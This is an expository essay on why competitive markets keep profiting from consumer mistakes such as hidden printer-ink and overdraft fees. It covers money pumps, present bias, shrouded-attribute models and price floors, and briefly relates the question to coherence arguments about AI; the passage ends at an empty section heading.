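# Why competitive markets keep exploiting consumer biases, and what that implies for AI coherence

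## What does it mean for a firm to exploit a consumer's bias?

Economists say a firm exploits a consumer's bias when it designs a price, contract or product to earn more from the buyer's systematic mistakes. A mistake is systematic if it leans in one direction, as when a person regularly guesses a bill too low rather than guessing too high as often as too low. Behavioural industrial organization, a young branch of economics, studies how firms treat such customers. Its standard examples include overdraft charges, credit-card interest and printer ink, which is the easiest of the three to quantify.

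The Canon PIXMA TR4722, an inkjet printer, often sells for around $60. *Cheapest Printers for Ink Costs*, a buying guide from the product-testing organization Consumer Reports, estimates that the Canon's ink costs about $148 a year, which brings the five-year total to about $800. An Epson printer with a refillable tank sells for roughly $350 and uses about $5 of ink a year, for a five-year total of about $375. After about two years, the Canon has cost more in total than the Epson.

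The $60 is the up-front price, which every buyer notices when choosing. The ink is a hidden fee (economists also call it a "shrouded" or "additional" price) for a naive consumer, who leaves it out of the comparison and pays it later. A sophisticated consumer foresees the charge and either takes it into account or avoids it. She may buy the Epson, or she may buy the Canon and hardly print. At a quarter of the usual ink use, the Canon would cost her about $245 over five years, well under the price of the Epson alone. A household that cannot spend $350 this month may also buy the Canon, knowing what the ink will cost. So we can't tell whether a buyer is naive from the purchase alone, without knowing what she expected.

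There is some evidence on this, though it is old. Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, cite a 2003 finding that only 3 percent of printer owners claimed to know the cost of printing when they bought the machine. They also looked for that cost on Hewlett-Packard's website and found it more clicks away from the printer's home page than any other fact about the printer. The company's then chief executive, Enrique Lores, said openly in an interview, "We lose money on the hardware, we make money on supplies," as TechFinitive reported in *HP CEO* (2024). In the same interview, according to HotHardware's *HP CEO Defends Bricking Printers*, he described a customer who acts as a sophisticated consumer would, by printing too little or using someone else's ink, as a bad investment.

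A fee can therefore be public and still hidden in this sense. In *Behavioral Industrial Organization*, Heidhues and Kőszegi (2018) report that referees often object to their models because firms disclose their prices. Heidhues and Kőszegi reply that one has to check whether buyers understand a disclosed price, and that the evidence suggests they often don't.

### High prices, hidden fees and money pumps

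People also say "exploitation" when a price is just high. Suppose Epson had no rivals and charged $600 for the tank printer. A customer who prints a lot and knows every figure might resent the price but still pay it. She has made no mistake, and better information would not change her choice. Fair or not, this is market power, which falls outside the definition above.

A buyer who faces a hidden fee gets something she wants but pays more than she expected. She may still come out ahead. A household that values printing at $250 a year gets $1,250 worth of printing from the Canon for $800, though the Epson would have been a far better choice. A household that values printing at $150 a year is worse off than it would be without a printer. The ink is just worth buying each year at $148, but once the price of the printer is included, the household has spent $800 on $750 worth of printing.

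A money pump is stranger than either. It is a series of trades, each acceptable to the person making it, that leaves her with strictly less than she began with. Imagine someone who judges printers by speed, print quality and compactness, and prefers whichever machine wins on two of the three:

| | Speed | Print quality | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printer A | best | middle | worst |
| Printer B | middle | worst | best |
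| Printer C | worst | best | middle |

She prefers A to B for its speed and quality, B to C for its speed and compactness, and C to A for its quality and compactness. Her preferences run in a circle, though the rule that produced them sounds reasonable. Suppose she owns A and would pay more than a dollar to switch to any printer she prefers to the one she has. A dealer offers her C for A and a dollar, then B for C and a dollar, then A for B and a dollar, and she accepts each time. She ends up with her old printer and three dollars less, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

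In this version, she can avoid the loss if she knows all the offers in advance. She can work out that she would accept the last swap, so agreeing to the second would leave her with A and less money. She would rather keep C, so she stops after one trade. But Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a philosophical defence of this kind of reasoning, describes a version that foresight does not block. The dealer first offers to let her keep A for good if she pays a dollar. If she refuses, he offers B for A. If she refuses again, he offers C for A. She knows she would take C at the last step, so at the middle step she would take B, since she prefers B to C. Her first choice is therefore between B and A minus a dollar, and she prefers A to B by more than a dollar. So she pays a dollar for a printer she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

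Her preferences are incoherent. A coherent agent has preferences and beliefs that fit together, in the standard case as if the agent were maximizing the expected value of a single utility function. That means one can assign a number u to every outcome such that the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when its average u, weighted by the probabilities, is higher. No numbers can do this for the woman with the printers, because u(A) would have to exceed u(B), u(B) exceed u(C), and u(C) exceed u(A). Avoiding circular preferences is not enough for coherence, however. The agent must be able to rank any two options (or count them as equal), an agent that ranks X at least as high as Y and Y at least as high as Z must rank X at least as high as Z, mixing the same third possibility into two gambles must not reverse their order, and small enough changes in probability must not flip a strict preference.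 Gustafsson thinks money pumps support the first three conditions, and almost support the last.

He also requires that the exploiter know nothing about the coming trades that the victim doesn't, because losing money to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. The printer dealer meets this condition because he could publish his whole plan in advance and still profit. A seller who relies on a hidden fee might not, since his profit depends on what the buyer has failed to take in.

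### Which mistakes are incoherent?

Heidhues and Kőszegi sort the errors that lead people to pay unexpected charges into three types: misunderstanding the contract, wrongly predicting one's own behaviour, and misunderstanding statistics. Inattention needs separate treatment because it relates to coherence differently.

| What goes wrong | Example | Could a coherent agent do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading a contract | An investor does not understand a fund's management fee | Yes |
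| Mispredicting one's own behaviour | A cardholder expects never to borrow on the card, then borrows | Yes, as far as the forecast goes |
| Misjudging a probability | A phone customer underestimates how much her calling varies from month to month | Usually |
| Not paying attention | A customer picks a bank account as if overdraft charges did not exist | Only if he does not know about them |

Coherence requires beliefs and preferences to fit together, and false beliefs can do that perfectly well. A buyer who is certain that ink for the Canon costs $10 a year expects to spend $110 over five years, compares this with $375 for the Epson, and buys the Canon. Her reasoning is faultless, but she is out by $690 because her belief about the ink is false. Her preferences aren't circular, so no sequence of swaps can pump her for money, but she does need to know what the ink actually costs.

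Mistaken beliefs about probabilities can be coherent or incoherent. The phone customer in the table has a wrong estimate, and providers can profit from it with a plan whose price per minute climbs steeply as she talks more, but her estimate doesn't contradict her other beliefs. Heidhues and Kőszegi also describe a model of quack medicine in which a patient sees one treatment succeed and concludes that the healer always succeeds. Even this is coherent if the patient was already convinced, however implausibly, that every healer either always cures or never does, because one success then shows that this healer always cures. By contrast, a shopper is incoherent if she thinks her printer is more likely to break down from a paper jam within a year than to break down at all within a year. No assignment of probabilities permits that, and someone could sell her warranties at prices that guarantee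 her a loss.

Whether inattention makes a customer incoherent depends on what he knows. If he has never heard of overdraft charges, he has a false belief about what the account costs. But a customer who knows about the charges, and still picks one account when the charge is in the headline and another when it is in a footnote, is incoherent, because he ranks the same two accounts in opposite orders depending on the layout of the page.

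Economists often require more than coherence before they call a consumer "rational." Gabaix and Laibson's rational buyers notice when a firm doesn't mention a price and infer that the price must be high. A buyer who trusts firms too much won't draw that inference, but may still be coherent. Heidhues and Kőszegi point out that all existing models of consumer mistakes assume such trusting buyers, who learn nothing about their own naivety when an offer seems too generous. They find this assumption highly plausible but concede that there is little evidence for it. If they are right, few of the people who pay hidden fees are incoherent, though most are mistaken.

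### Present bias

Present bias is both, and its two halves are easy to confuse. It means giving extra weight to immediate costs and benefits, so that people do not follow tomorrow the plans they make today. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, illustrate it with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. On February 1, nearly everyone picks the seven hours, but on April 1 most people would put the work off.

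The usual formula for a person's total utility, seen from period t, is

U(t) = u(t) + β[δu(t+1) + δ²u(t+2) + δ³u(t+3) + …]

Here u is the pleasure or pain felt in each period, δ is ordinary patience, and β, when it is below one, reduces the weight of everything in the future. Take the values Laibson (2018) uses to build intuition, β = ½ and δ = 1. On February 1 both jobs lie in the future, so they count as 3.5 and 4 hours, and the person prefers April 1. When April 1 arrives, she postpones, even though she has learned nothing new, because the job now counts as its full 7 hours while the later one still counts as 4.

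That reversal is the inconsistency, whether or not the person foresees it. O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish "sophisticates", who know they will want to postpone, from "naifs", who believe that on April 1 they will feel as they do in February. Both have the same preferences, with the same β, and differ only in what they believe about their future selves. The naif's belief is a factual error of a kind that a coherent agent could make.

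The difference between a naif and a sophisticate matters a great deal to a seller. Suppose a naif is already scheduled to do the eight hours of work on April 15. In February she will pay a dollar to move the job to April 1, and on April 1 she will pay another dollar to move it back. She ends up with her original schedule and two dollars less, which makes her a money pump. A sophisticate with the same time-inconsistent preferences refuses the first trade because she knows she would undo it. She might pay for a contract that truly bound her to April 1. O'Donoghue and Rabin take the existence of Christmas savings clubs and alcohol clinics as evidence that some people do know themselves this well, though they think most of us are a bit of both. Yariv and Laibson (2004), in *Safety in Markets*, reach a similar conclusion about markets in general. When trading is costly, they find, a series of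 trades that leaves someone strictly worse off is plausible only if she has inaccurate beliefs about her own future behaviour.

Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, prefer "present focus" to "present bias" because "bias" prejudges the behaviour as a mistake. They add that a person can choose differently for today than for tomorrow without any change in her preferences, for instance when ice cream tempts her only if it is in the room. The objection is fair because wanting things now is not obviously an error, though wrongly predicting what one will want is.

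Impatience also explains little about the printer. A buyer who gives all later payments half their weight counts the Canon as $60 plus half of $740, which is $430, and the Epson as $350 plus half of $25, which is $362.50. She still buys the Epson. (The theory is about pains and pleasures, so this calculation uses money as a stand-in and treats each payment as a pain felt on the day she makes it.) The Canon would look better only if she gave later payments less than about 0.4 of their weight. If someone who prints the usual amount and has $350 to spend buys the Canon, the more likely reason is that she never added up the costs.

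### Why competition makes this a puzzle

None of this would be surprising if the sellers were monopolists. Heidhues and Kőszegi define a competitive market as one in which a firm that raises its up-front price a little loses customers to a rival, whereas a monopolist would lose only customers who decide to buy nothing. Competition is perfect when buyers regard the rival products as interchangeable. This definition concerns only the price that buyers notice, so firms can compete hard over the $60 up-front price and hardly at all over the $148.

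The $60 inkjet with expensive cartridges is still on sale, even though it seems that competition should end this kind of pricing. Gabaix and Laibson attribute to Shapiro (1995) the classic argument that a rival should explain the hidden fee to the first firm's customers, offer them an honest price, and take their business. A second argument is that if buyers expect the worst of any firm that conceals a price, the firm with the cheapest ink gains by advertising it, the next cheapest must follow so that buyers don't assume its ink is the most expensive, and soon no firm hides its price. Printer buyers already have much of the choice and information that these arguments rely on. Tank printers are on sale, a well-known magazine calculates the running costs for its readers, and the head of a leading manufacturer has explained the business model in an interview.

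Laibson and Yariv (2007) rule out the crudest kind of exploitation by proving that in a competitive equilibrium no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what she owns, even if her preferences are non-standard and her beliefs about her own future behaviour are wrong. Their result doesn't rule out a buyer paying $800 when she meant to pay less, because she has a working printer in return. Whether competition returns the difference to her through a cheaper machine depends on how firms set the two prices together.

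The puzzle interests people who ask whether AI systems must become coherent. One reason to expect coherence is that an agent with inconsistent preferences stands to lose things it values, so it is under some pressure, of unknown strength, to become consistent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) examines this argument. Sellers have long profited from shoppers' mistakes, and if shoppers still make them, then either the pressure is weak or it does not apply to mistakes of this kind.

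## Should competition protect consumers from their own mistakes?

Competition could help the buyer of the $60 printer by forcing firms to give back what they earn on the ink, or by correcting her mistake. *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) has an example that separates the two. A customer believes that eating an apple will save her life, so she would pay $10 million for one. She pays only the ordinary price, because many sellers compete and all of them charge everyone the same. If she believes instead that only apples from one particular farm will save her, and the farmer knows it, he can charge her close to $10 million. She is equally mistaken in both cases, so competition among sellers makes her error harmless without correcting it.

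### Why money pumps need a monopolist

Yariv and Laibson proved that nobody in a competitive equilibrium trades her way to strictly less than she started with, and their theorem rests on the same idea. In Laibson's example, a woman owns 3 units of food for today, 2 for tomorrow and 1 for the day after. Her pleasure on each day is the logarithm of what she eats, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. She has present bias with β = ½ and δ = 1, and she is naive about it. Today she gives tomorrow and the day after equal weight, so she wants to eat the same amount on both. When tomorrow comes, she will want to eat twice as much that day as on the next.

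| Food on days 1, 2 and 3 | One monopolist trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the trade on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the trade on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

A monopolist takes as much food as a consumer will give up to even out her food over the last two days, then does the same when she wants it uneven again, so she ends up with less food on every day. Competing traders swap food between days one for one. She moves half a unit from day 2 to day 3, changes her mind, and moves it back at the same price, which leaves her with the food she started with.

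A consumer who trades at market prices can't end up with less of everything unless she throws something away. Every trade exchanges things of equal value, so what she holds is always worth what she started with, and less of everything would be worth less. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) sets out the assumptions behind this argument. Buyers must know today's and tomorrow's prices, and those prices must not change. A person's utility must also be a sum of separate terms, one for each period, and each term must rise with consumption at a slowing rate. Her beliefs about her own future behaviour can be wrong to any degree.

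The result depends on the assumption about separate terms. Yariv and Laibson construct a counterexample without it, in which a person cares on day 1 only about what she will consume on day 3, but on day 2 will save less the richer she is. With all prices at one, we can choose the numbers so that on day 2 she saves nothing if she has one unit of wealth and all of it if she has half a unit. She foresees this perfectly on day 1, so she throws half her wealth away.

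Prices also have to be the same for buying and selling. If a broker charges the woman with the food a small commission on each trade, she pays it twice and ends up with her original food minus two commissions, even if the broker only covers his costs. A sophisticate would foresee this and keep her 3, 2 and 1. For this reason, Yariv and Laibson linked money pumps under costly trading to false beliefs in 2004.

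Competition can also leave a consumer worse off without reducing her wealth. In another of Laibson's examples, the woman starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units, and competitive trading again takes her to 3, 2 and 1. She still has six units, so she hasn't been money-pumped, but on each of the three days she would prefer what she started with to what she ends up with. A sophisticate ends up in the same place unless she can buy a contract that binds her later self, which a naif sees no reason to buy.

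Under the theorem's conditions, people with inconsistent preferences keep their wealth, just as consistent people do. This defeats two money-pump arguments that, according to Laibson, economists have used to dismiss odd preferences. The first is that people who have them will go broke and stop mattering to the economy. The second is that we hardly ever see anyone go broke this way, so such people must be rare. Yariv and Laibson write that the absence of money pumps "does not distinguish standard and non-standard preferences."

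Selden and Wei show that a present-biased person with logarithmic utility consumes, at any fixed prices, exactly what some fully consistent person would. For the woman above, the consistent counterpart weights the three days 1, ⅔ and ⅓, holds 3, 2 and 1, and never trades. An observer who saw only their meals could not tell them apart, but one who also saw the trades could. It is less clear how general this result is, since Yariv and Laibson's own summaries differ. In 2004 they reported that a consistent model can, under mild conditions, explain any pattern of demand, though it will predict poorly from one market to another. By 2007 they stressed that inconsistent preferences do produce different outcomes, and offered a test for such preferences.

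### Where the hidden fee goes

Heidhues and Kőszegi provide a simple model of how firms set the two prices, which we can apply to the buyer who overpays for a working printer. The model has two firms, which could be banks.

The two banks are at opposite ends of a street of length one, and their customers are spread evenly along it. A customer at distance d from a bank loses td by using it. Distance stands for anything that makes one bank suit her better than the other, so the larger t is, the more a bank can raise its price before customers leave. Going without an account involves the same trip, so distance doesn't affect whether she wants one. An account costs a bank c to run and is worth v to a customer. Each bank sets an up-front price f and a hidden fee of at most a. A share α of customers are naive. The rest foresee the fee and, for now, avoid it at no cost.

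Both banks charge the largest fee they can, because raising it drives nobody away: the naive ignore it and the sophisticated don't pay it. An average customer therefore brings in f + αa − c. If the rival bank charges g, everyone living closer than ½ + (g − f)/2t chooses the first bank, whose profit is

(f + αa − c) × (½ + (g − f)/2t)

Adding a dollar to f earns a dollar from each customer who stays, but drives away 1/2t customers, each worth f + αa − c. At the best price the gain and the loss are equal. When both banks charge the same, each serves half the street, so ½ = (f + αa − c)/2t, and therefore

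f = c + t − αa

Nobody pays more than v up front, so the price is this amount or v, whichever is lower.

Below that cap, a bank earns t per customer regardless of how large the fee is or how many people fall for it, because all the fee revenue comes off the up-front price. If every customer is naive, each pays f + a = c + t, the same total that fully informed customers would pay. Economists call this result safety in markets.

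Competition returns the money from the fee to customers but doesn't correct their mistake. The fee is at its maximum whatever the value of t, so stronger competition lowers only the price that customers notice. Heidhues and Kőszegi cite some evidence for this from Portuguese driving schools, which charge one price for the basic course and another for students who have to repeat the exam. Seim and colleagues (2016) found that the basic price falls as the number of competing schools rises, while the price for repeaters does not. In a survey, many students did not know about the repeat charge.

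Heidhues and Kőszegi show that, under perfect competition, customers get whichever product looks best to them among those that firms can sell without losing money. This holds even if some firms are benevolent. A bank that cares only about its customers' welfare, but has to cover its costs, cannot offer naive customers a better deal that they would accept.

### Who pays for whom

Suppose the two banks are interchangeable (t = 0), an account costs $50 a year to run, and the largest possible hidden fee is also $50. Suppose a customer can avoid the fee with $10 worth of effort, such as checking her balance every few days. Laibson uses a bank example of the same form.

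| Naive share of customers | Up-front price | A naive customer pays | A sophisticated customer bears (including effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $0 | $50 | |
| Half | $25 | $75 | $35 |
| A quarter | $37.50 | $87.50 | $47.50 |

The banks break even in every row. When half the customers are naive, a bank loses $25 on each sophisticated customer and makes it back on a naive one. Naive customers subsidize sophisticated ones, and each pays more when there are fewer of them, so they avoid overpaying only when everybody else is naive too. The $10 of effort by each sophisticated customer is also wasted. With half the customers naive, the average customer bears $55 in charges and effort for an account that costs $50. If fewer than a fifth were naive, the effort would exceed the subsidy, and sophisticated customers would be better off with an honest $50 account.

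Careful shoppers can help or harm careless ones, depending on the mistake, as Grubb (2015) explains in *Behavioral Consumers in Industrial Organization*. If careless shoppers fail to look for the lowest price, careful ones help them, because firms keep prices down for everyone to avoid losing the careful ones. But if careless shoppers overlook a fee, they tend to subsidize the careful ones. Who subsidizes whom matters most where the careless are also poorer. Heidhues and Kőszegi mention a judge who called Britain's mix of free bank accounts and high overdraft charges a "reverse Robin Hood exercise".

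### When firms keep the money

In the formula, a dollar of fee revenue lowers the up-front price by as much as a dollar of extra cost raises it. In real markets, firms may not pass on all of either. Grubb defines the pass-through rate as the share of a small cost increase that reaches customers. If that rate is below one, as some researchers argue it is for credit cards, firms keep part of their revenue from hidden fees.

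If an account is worth $80 to its owner, a monopoly bank can capture all of that value by charging $80 up front, and then collect the $50 fee as well. A naive customer pays $130 and is $50 worse off than with no account, while an informed customer, who avoids the fee, breaks even. Under perfect competition with only naive customers, each would pay $50 and come out $30 ahead. Competition is therefore worth $80 to a naive customer but only $30 to an informed one. This is a good argument for antitrust policy, even if competition doesn't help anyone understand fees.

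Firms can also make a profit in a competitive market if something stops the up-front price from falling. Suppose the hidden fee in the example is $80 and all the customers are naive. An account costs the bank $50, so to make no profit it would have to pay each customer $30 to open one. Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka point out in *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets* that this payment would attract people who have no use for an account and will take the trouble to avoid the fee. If that trouble is worthwhile to them only for more than $10, a bank can't safely pay more than $10. Ordinary customers then pay $80 and get $10 back, so the bank collects $70 for an account that costs it $50.

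The price floor changes the case for regulation because it means a fee cap can save customers money. Critics of fee caps often object that firms will make up the lost revenue elsewhere, and they would be right if the up-front price could fall freely. A $60 cap on the fee would then shrink the payment for opening an account from $30 to $10, and customers would pay $50 in total either way. With the floor in place, banks already pay only $10, so the same cap saves each customer $20, all of it out of the banks' profits. Heidhues and colleagues warn of side effects, though. A limit on cash withdrawal charges, for instance, might leave fewer cash machines.

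Price floors have other sources too. If a printer with cartridges included costs less than a replacement set, customers can buy a new printer whenever the ink runs out. Laibson once found a Hewlett-Packard printer on sale for $29.99 with its cartridges included, and replacement cartridges for $29.99, which puts the printer at the floor. In the United States, the Investment Company Act of 1940 effectively stops mutual funds from paying new investors a bonus for joining, so a fund that earns a lot from management fees its investors overlook can't use such bonuses to compete those earnings away.

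Once a floor holds, firms also have a reason to invent new hidden fees. Suppose one bank adds a clause that earns another $10 per customer, and every rival copies it the next day. The up-front price can't fall any further, so every bank earns $10 more per customer. If the bank had instead invented an improvement worth $10 to customers, it would have gained nothing once its rivals copied it. Without a floor, neither invention would raise profits, because competition would return the extra fee revenue to customers.

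A case that Heidhues and Kőszegi sketch, but have not developed into a full model, suggests that a little distrust, aimed only at bargains, can leave customers worse off than none. As before, an account costs a bank $50 to run and the hidden fee is $50, but customers wrongly believe that the cost is $40 and that only one bank in a hundred can get away with a hidden fee. Every bank charges $40 up front, and customers expect to pay $40.50 on average. If a bank cut its price to $30, it would seem to be losing money, so customers would conclude that it charged a hidden fee, expect to pay $80 in total, and stay away. The price therefore stays at $40, all the banks charge the hidden fee, and each collects $90 per customer. If customers had suspected nothing, competition would have brought their total down to $50.

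Customers who cannot compare offers weaken competition in a different way. If shoppers take in only half of every price, a one-dollar discount attracts half as many of them, and in the duopoly the markup doubles from t to 2t. Random confusion has a similar effect, even though it isn't a bias, because some customers will always overrate a given firm's product. More sellers may not help much. Laibson reports that if customers' errors follow a bell curve, going from 10 sellers to 100 cuts the markup only to 61 percent of its earlier level, and even a million sellers cut it only to 32 percent. In the textbook case, the same increase from 10 to 100 would cut it to a tenth. Since the markup grows with the amount of confusion, firms also gain by making their offers harder to understand.

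### Buying things that cost more than they are worth

The mistake can do damage even when firms make no profit from it. In the earlier market with only naive customers, the account costs $50 to run, the up-front price is $0 and the hidden fee is $50. Someone who values an account at $30 will open one because it looks free. She pays $50 and loses $20, while the bank breaks even. Nobody gets her $20, because the bank spent it on running an account she would have turned down at its true price. The same happens whenever the product's value v lies between c − a (its cost minus the hidden fee) and c, so the safety result also requires that the product be worth more than it costs to make.

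For bank accounts this may not matter much, since nearly everybody should have one. In the American credit-card market, Heidhues and Kőszegi have estimated that the excess could be as high as half the size of the market, though they call for more research because the answer depends on how strongly supply and demand respond to price. But where firms have market power, prices are too high and too few people buy, so customers who underestimate the price may bring sales closer to the right level. Heidhues and Kőszegi accept this logic but reject it as a basis for policy. They argue that the same reasoning would support letting polluting firms collude, since higher prices would reduce their dirty output.

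In their model of consumer credit, even a small mistake can lead a borrower to pay interest she expected to avoid. She can repay a loan next month without interest or, for a charge, a month later. Suppose that next month she will give a later payment 0.8 of the weight of an immediate one, but now believes she will give it 0.81. A lender who knows this charges 25 percent for the delay. When next month comes, paying $125 later feels to her like paying $100 now, which is just enough to make her put it off. She had expected it to feel like $101.25, so she had planned to repay on time.

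Competing lenders make no profit because they use perks such as airline miles to return the interest that a borrower does not expect to pay. But each dollar lent still brings in 25 cents of this interest, so they compete by offering larger loans. If all borrowers are alike, each borrows until the last dollar is worth only 75 cents to her. A slightly more accurate forecast would not help her, because any belief above 0.8, however close, leads to the same loan.

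## Why does no rival win customers by exposing a hidden fee?

In the version of the bank example where half the customers are naive, an account costs $50 a year to run, and every bank charges $25 up front plus a hidden fee of $50. A naive customer pays $75, while a sophisticated one avoids the fee with $10 worth of effort. An honest rival could try to win customers by warning the public about the fee and offering a plain account for $50. Shapiro expected competition to work this way, and Gabaix and Laibson built their 2006 model to show why it often doesn't.

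Suppose the rival can advertise for free and its warning reaches some of the naive customers. Those who miss it still see $25 at the old bank and $50 at the new one, so they stay. Those who take it in learn about the fee and how to avoid it. Staying at the old bank now means $25 in charges and $10 worth of effort, or $35 in all, which is less than the rival's $50, so they stay too. Each informed customer is $40 better off and the old bank loses $50 in fees on each, but the rival gains no customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing.

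The rival can't solve the problem by matching the $35 price, because it would lose $15 on every account. The old bank also can't get rid of its educated customers, because they look just like the naive ones when they sign up, and raising the up-front price would drive both groups away.

If most of the old bank's customers learned to dodge the $25 fee, the bank might have to stop charging that much. The model rules out such a response because all firms set their prices and decide what to advertise at the same time, but a response wouldn't help the rival much anyway. If hiding the fee became unprofitable, the other banks would also sell honest accounts at cost, and the rival would get no reward for its warning. Gabaix and Laibson find that the industry earns the same profit whether firms hide the fee or reveal it.

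### How many naive customers does it take?

The full model has three steps. First, each bank sets its up-front price and its fee, and decides whether to hide the fee or advertise it for free. Next, customers choose a bank. Sophisticated customers who can't see a bank's fee assume, correctly, that it is as high as possible. Naive customers ignore the fee unless some bank's advertising reaches them, which makes them wary of fees at every bank. Anyone who is thinking about the fee can then spend the $10 of effort to avoid it. Finally, everyone sees the fee, and those who took no precautions pay it. The fee has a ceiling, here $50, because at some point customers would close their accounts or complain, or the law would stop the bank.

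A bank can earn money from the fee in two ways. It can hide a $50 fee and collect it from naive customers only, or it can advertise a $10 fee, which is just low enough that nobody bothers to avoid it, and collect it from everyone. If α is the naive share, a the highest possible fee and e the cost of avoiding it, hiding brings in αa per customer and openness brings in e. Hiding therefore survives when

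α > e/a

With these numbers, the fee stays hidden only if more than 20 percent of customers are naive. At exactly 20 percent, a sophisticated customer's subsidy just covers her effort to avoid the fee. If fewer are naive, banks charge $40 up front and advertise a $10 fee. Everyone then pays $50, and nobody wastes effort avoiding the fee.

Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a hotel room that costs $100 to supply. Guests who don't think ahead spend $20 on parking, phone calls and room service, while careful guests avoid these charges with $10 worth of effort. Since $10 is half of $20, hotels will keep hiding the charges only if more than half the guests are naive. Gabaix and Laibson also describe a Chase credit card that, in the mid-2000s, charged no interest on balances transferred from other cards. The fine print let Chase apply a customer's payments to the free balance first, while anything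 she bought with the card built up interest at the full rate. A sophisticated customer could transfer a balance, buy nothing with the card and enjoy a free loan, so a rival that explained the trap to her would have sent her to Chase.

The curse weakens when a fee is hard to avoid. If half the customers are naive but avoiding the $50 fee takes $30 of effort, an educated customer at the old bank bears the $25 up-front price plus the effort, or $55 in total. She leaves for the honest bank, which charges $50. If nobody can avoid the fee, she gets no subsidy. Everyone pays the $50 fee and the up-front price falls to zero, so the honest rival's $50 account is no cheaper and still wins no customers.

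Shapiro's argument does work if an unavoidable fee also wastes money, as Heidhues and Kőszegi show. Suppose each bank spends $8 per customer on collecting the fee and handling complaints. Competing banks then charge $8 up front and $50 later, for a total of $58. A rival that explains the later fee and charges a plain $55 wins the educated customers and earns $5 on each, because it saves $8 and passes on only $3.

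Hiding a fee is also less profitable when customers learn from experience. Suppose each customer encounters the fee ten times, and a naive customer pays it five times before she starts avoiding it. A hidden fee now brings in $250 from each naive customer, while an open fee of $10 brings in $100 from every customer, so hiding is more profitable only if more than 40 percent of customers are naive. Gabaix and Laibson think that firms hide a new fee until enough customers have learned about it, then move on to another.

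Even where hiding fees is profitable, a market in which every bank advertises them may also be stable. Suppose half the customers are naive, all the other banks advertise their fees, and the advertising reaches 70 percent of the naive. Only 15 percent of all customers are then still naive, so the last bank does better to advertise its fees too. But no single bank can move the market to that outcome. Gabaix and Laibson suggest that a bank's warning might make people think about fees only at that bank. In that case, a bank that advertises "overdrafts for only $5" would look $5 more expensive than its rivals.

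### Profits worth protecting

In Gabaix and Laibson's model, hiding the fee earns banks nothing extra. If the up-front price can't fall below some floor, they keep part of the fee, so an honest bank has something to gain by taking the others' customers. *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017) studies markets with such a floor.

Suppose a law forbids banks to pay people for opening accounts. All customers are naive, and nobody can avoid the hidden fee of $80. The up-front price falls to zero but can't go lower, so customers pay $80 for an account that costs $50 to run. Two banks share the market equally, so each earns $30 on half the customers, or $15 per customer in the whole market. A bank that exposes the fee can win the other half too, but only at a total price that people are willing to pay once they understand the fee.

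| What the account is worth to a customer | Most that an honest bank can charge | Its profit per customer in the market | Profit from hiding the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | just under $80 | just under $30 | $15 |
| $60 | $60 | $10 | $15 |
| $40 | $40 | loss of $10 | $15 |

If the account is worth $100, either bank will expose the fee, because it can cut its total price from $80 to $79 and take the whole market. If the account is worth only $60, a customer who discovers that she has been paying $80 will close it rather than move to a bank that charges $79. To win her, a bank that exposed the fee would have to cut its total price to $60, and it earns more by keeping the fee hidden.

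In general, when the total price is higher than the product's value v, a firm with market share s prefers to hide the fee if

s × (total price − c) ≥ v − c

where c is the cost of supplying one customer. More competitors make this harder to satisfy. With four equal banks and an account worth $60, hiding earns each bank only $7.50 per customer in the market, while exposing the fee would earn $10, so one of them will do it. But if the account is worth $40, no number of banks is enough. An educated customer won't even pay what the account costs to run, so a bank that educates people destroys the market it hopes to win. The safest products to hide fees on are therefore those worth less than they cost to make.

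A better product elsewhere can make a bank even less likely to expose the fee. In the earlier example of an account worth $100, a bank would expose the fee. That changes if credit unions can run an equally good account for $40 and compete its price down to $40. Naive customers still prefer the banks, which seem to charge nothing. If a bank exposes the fee, its customers will go to the credit unions, whose price it can't match. The credit unions have no reason to expose it either, because they sell at cost and earn nothing on a new customer. Heidhues and Kőszegi suggest that something like this protects managed mutual funds, because investors who understood the fees would move to cheap index funds, which earn their managers very little. In an experiment that Gabaix and Laibson cite, MBA students avoided funds with high management fees only when the researchers pointed the fees out.

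Even a warning that would reach every customer doesn't solve the problem if issuing it costs anything, because each firm would rather another firm paid for it. Heidhues and colleagues find that if hiding the fee is one possible equilibrium in a market when warnings are free, it is the only equilibrium when they cost something.

Brokers and financial advisers can sell either product, but commissions can keep them quiet about hidden fees. Heidhues and Kőszegi describe a model by Murooka in which an honest firm and a deceptive one compete to pay them commissions. The deceptive firm pays its commissions out of the hidden fee, so the larger the fee, the more it can offer. Advisers therefore expose small fees and keep quiet about large ones. Customers are worse off than if advisers had been unable to educate anyone, because the firm recovers the money it pays for the advisers' silence from its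 customers.

### Educating half the customers

Someone without a product to sell, such as a consumer magazine, a school or perhaps an AI assistant, may still warn people. But a warning that reaches only some customers can hurt the rest. In the earlier example of a $50 fee with no price floor, everyone pays $50 in total when all customers are naive. If half of them learn to avoid the fee, the up-front price rises from zero to $25. The educated customers pay that $25 and spend effort equivalent to $10 avoiding the fee, so they are $15 better off. The others pay $75 and are $25 worse off.

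Teaching more customers about the hidden fee makes the outcome worse at first. When 30 percent of customers are naive, each of them pays $85, and at 21 percent each pays $89.50. Wasted effort also grows, because, as Gabaix and Laibson show, it equals the cost of avoiding the fee times the share of customers who avoid it. Once the naive share drops below 20 percent, the banks switch to the open fee of $10 and everybody pays $50.

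Everybody paid that at the start, so in this market even a perfect education campaign saves nobody any money. Education would do more good where a price floor lets firms keep the fee. In the market with the $80 fee, educating everyone would lower the total price by $30. It would also help people who open an account that is worth less to them than it costs.

### Confusing some customers and targeting others

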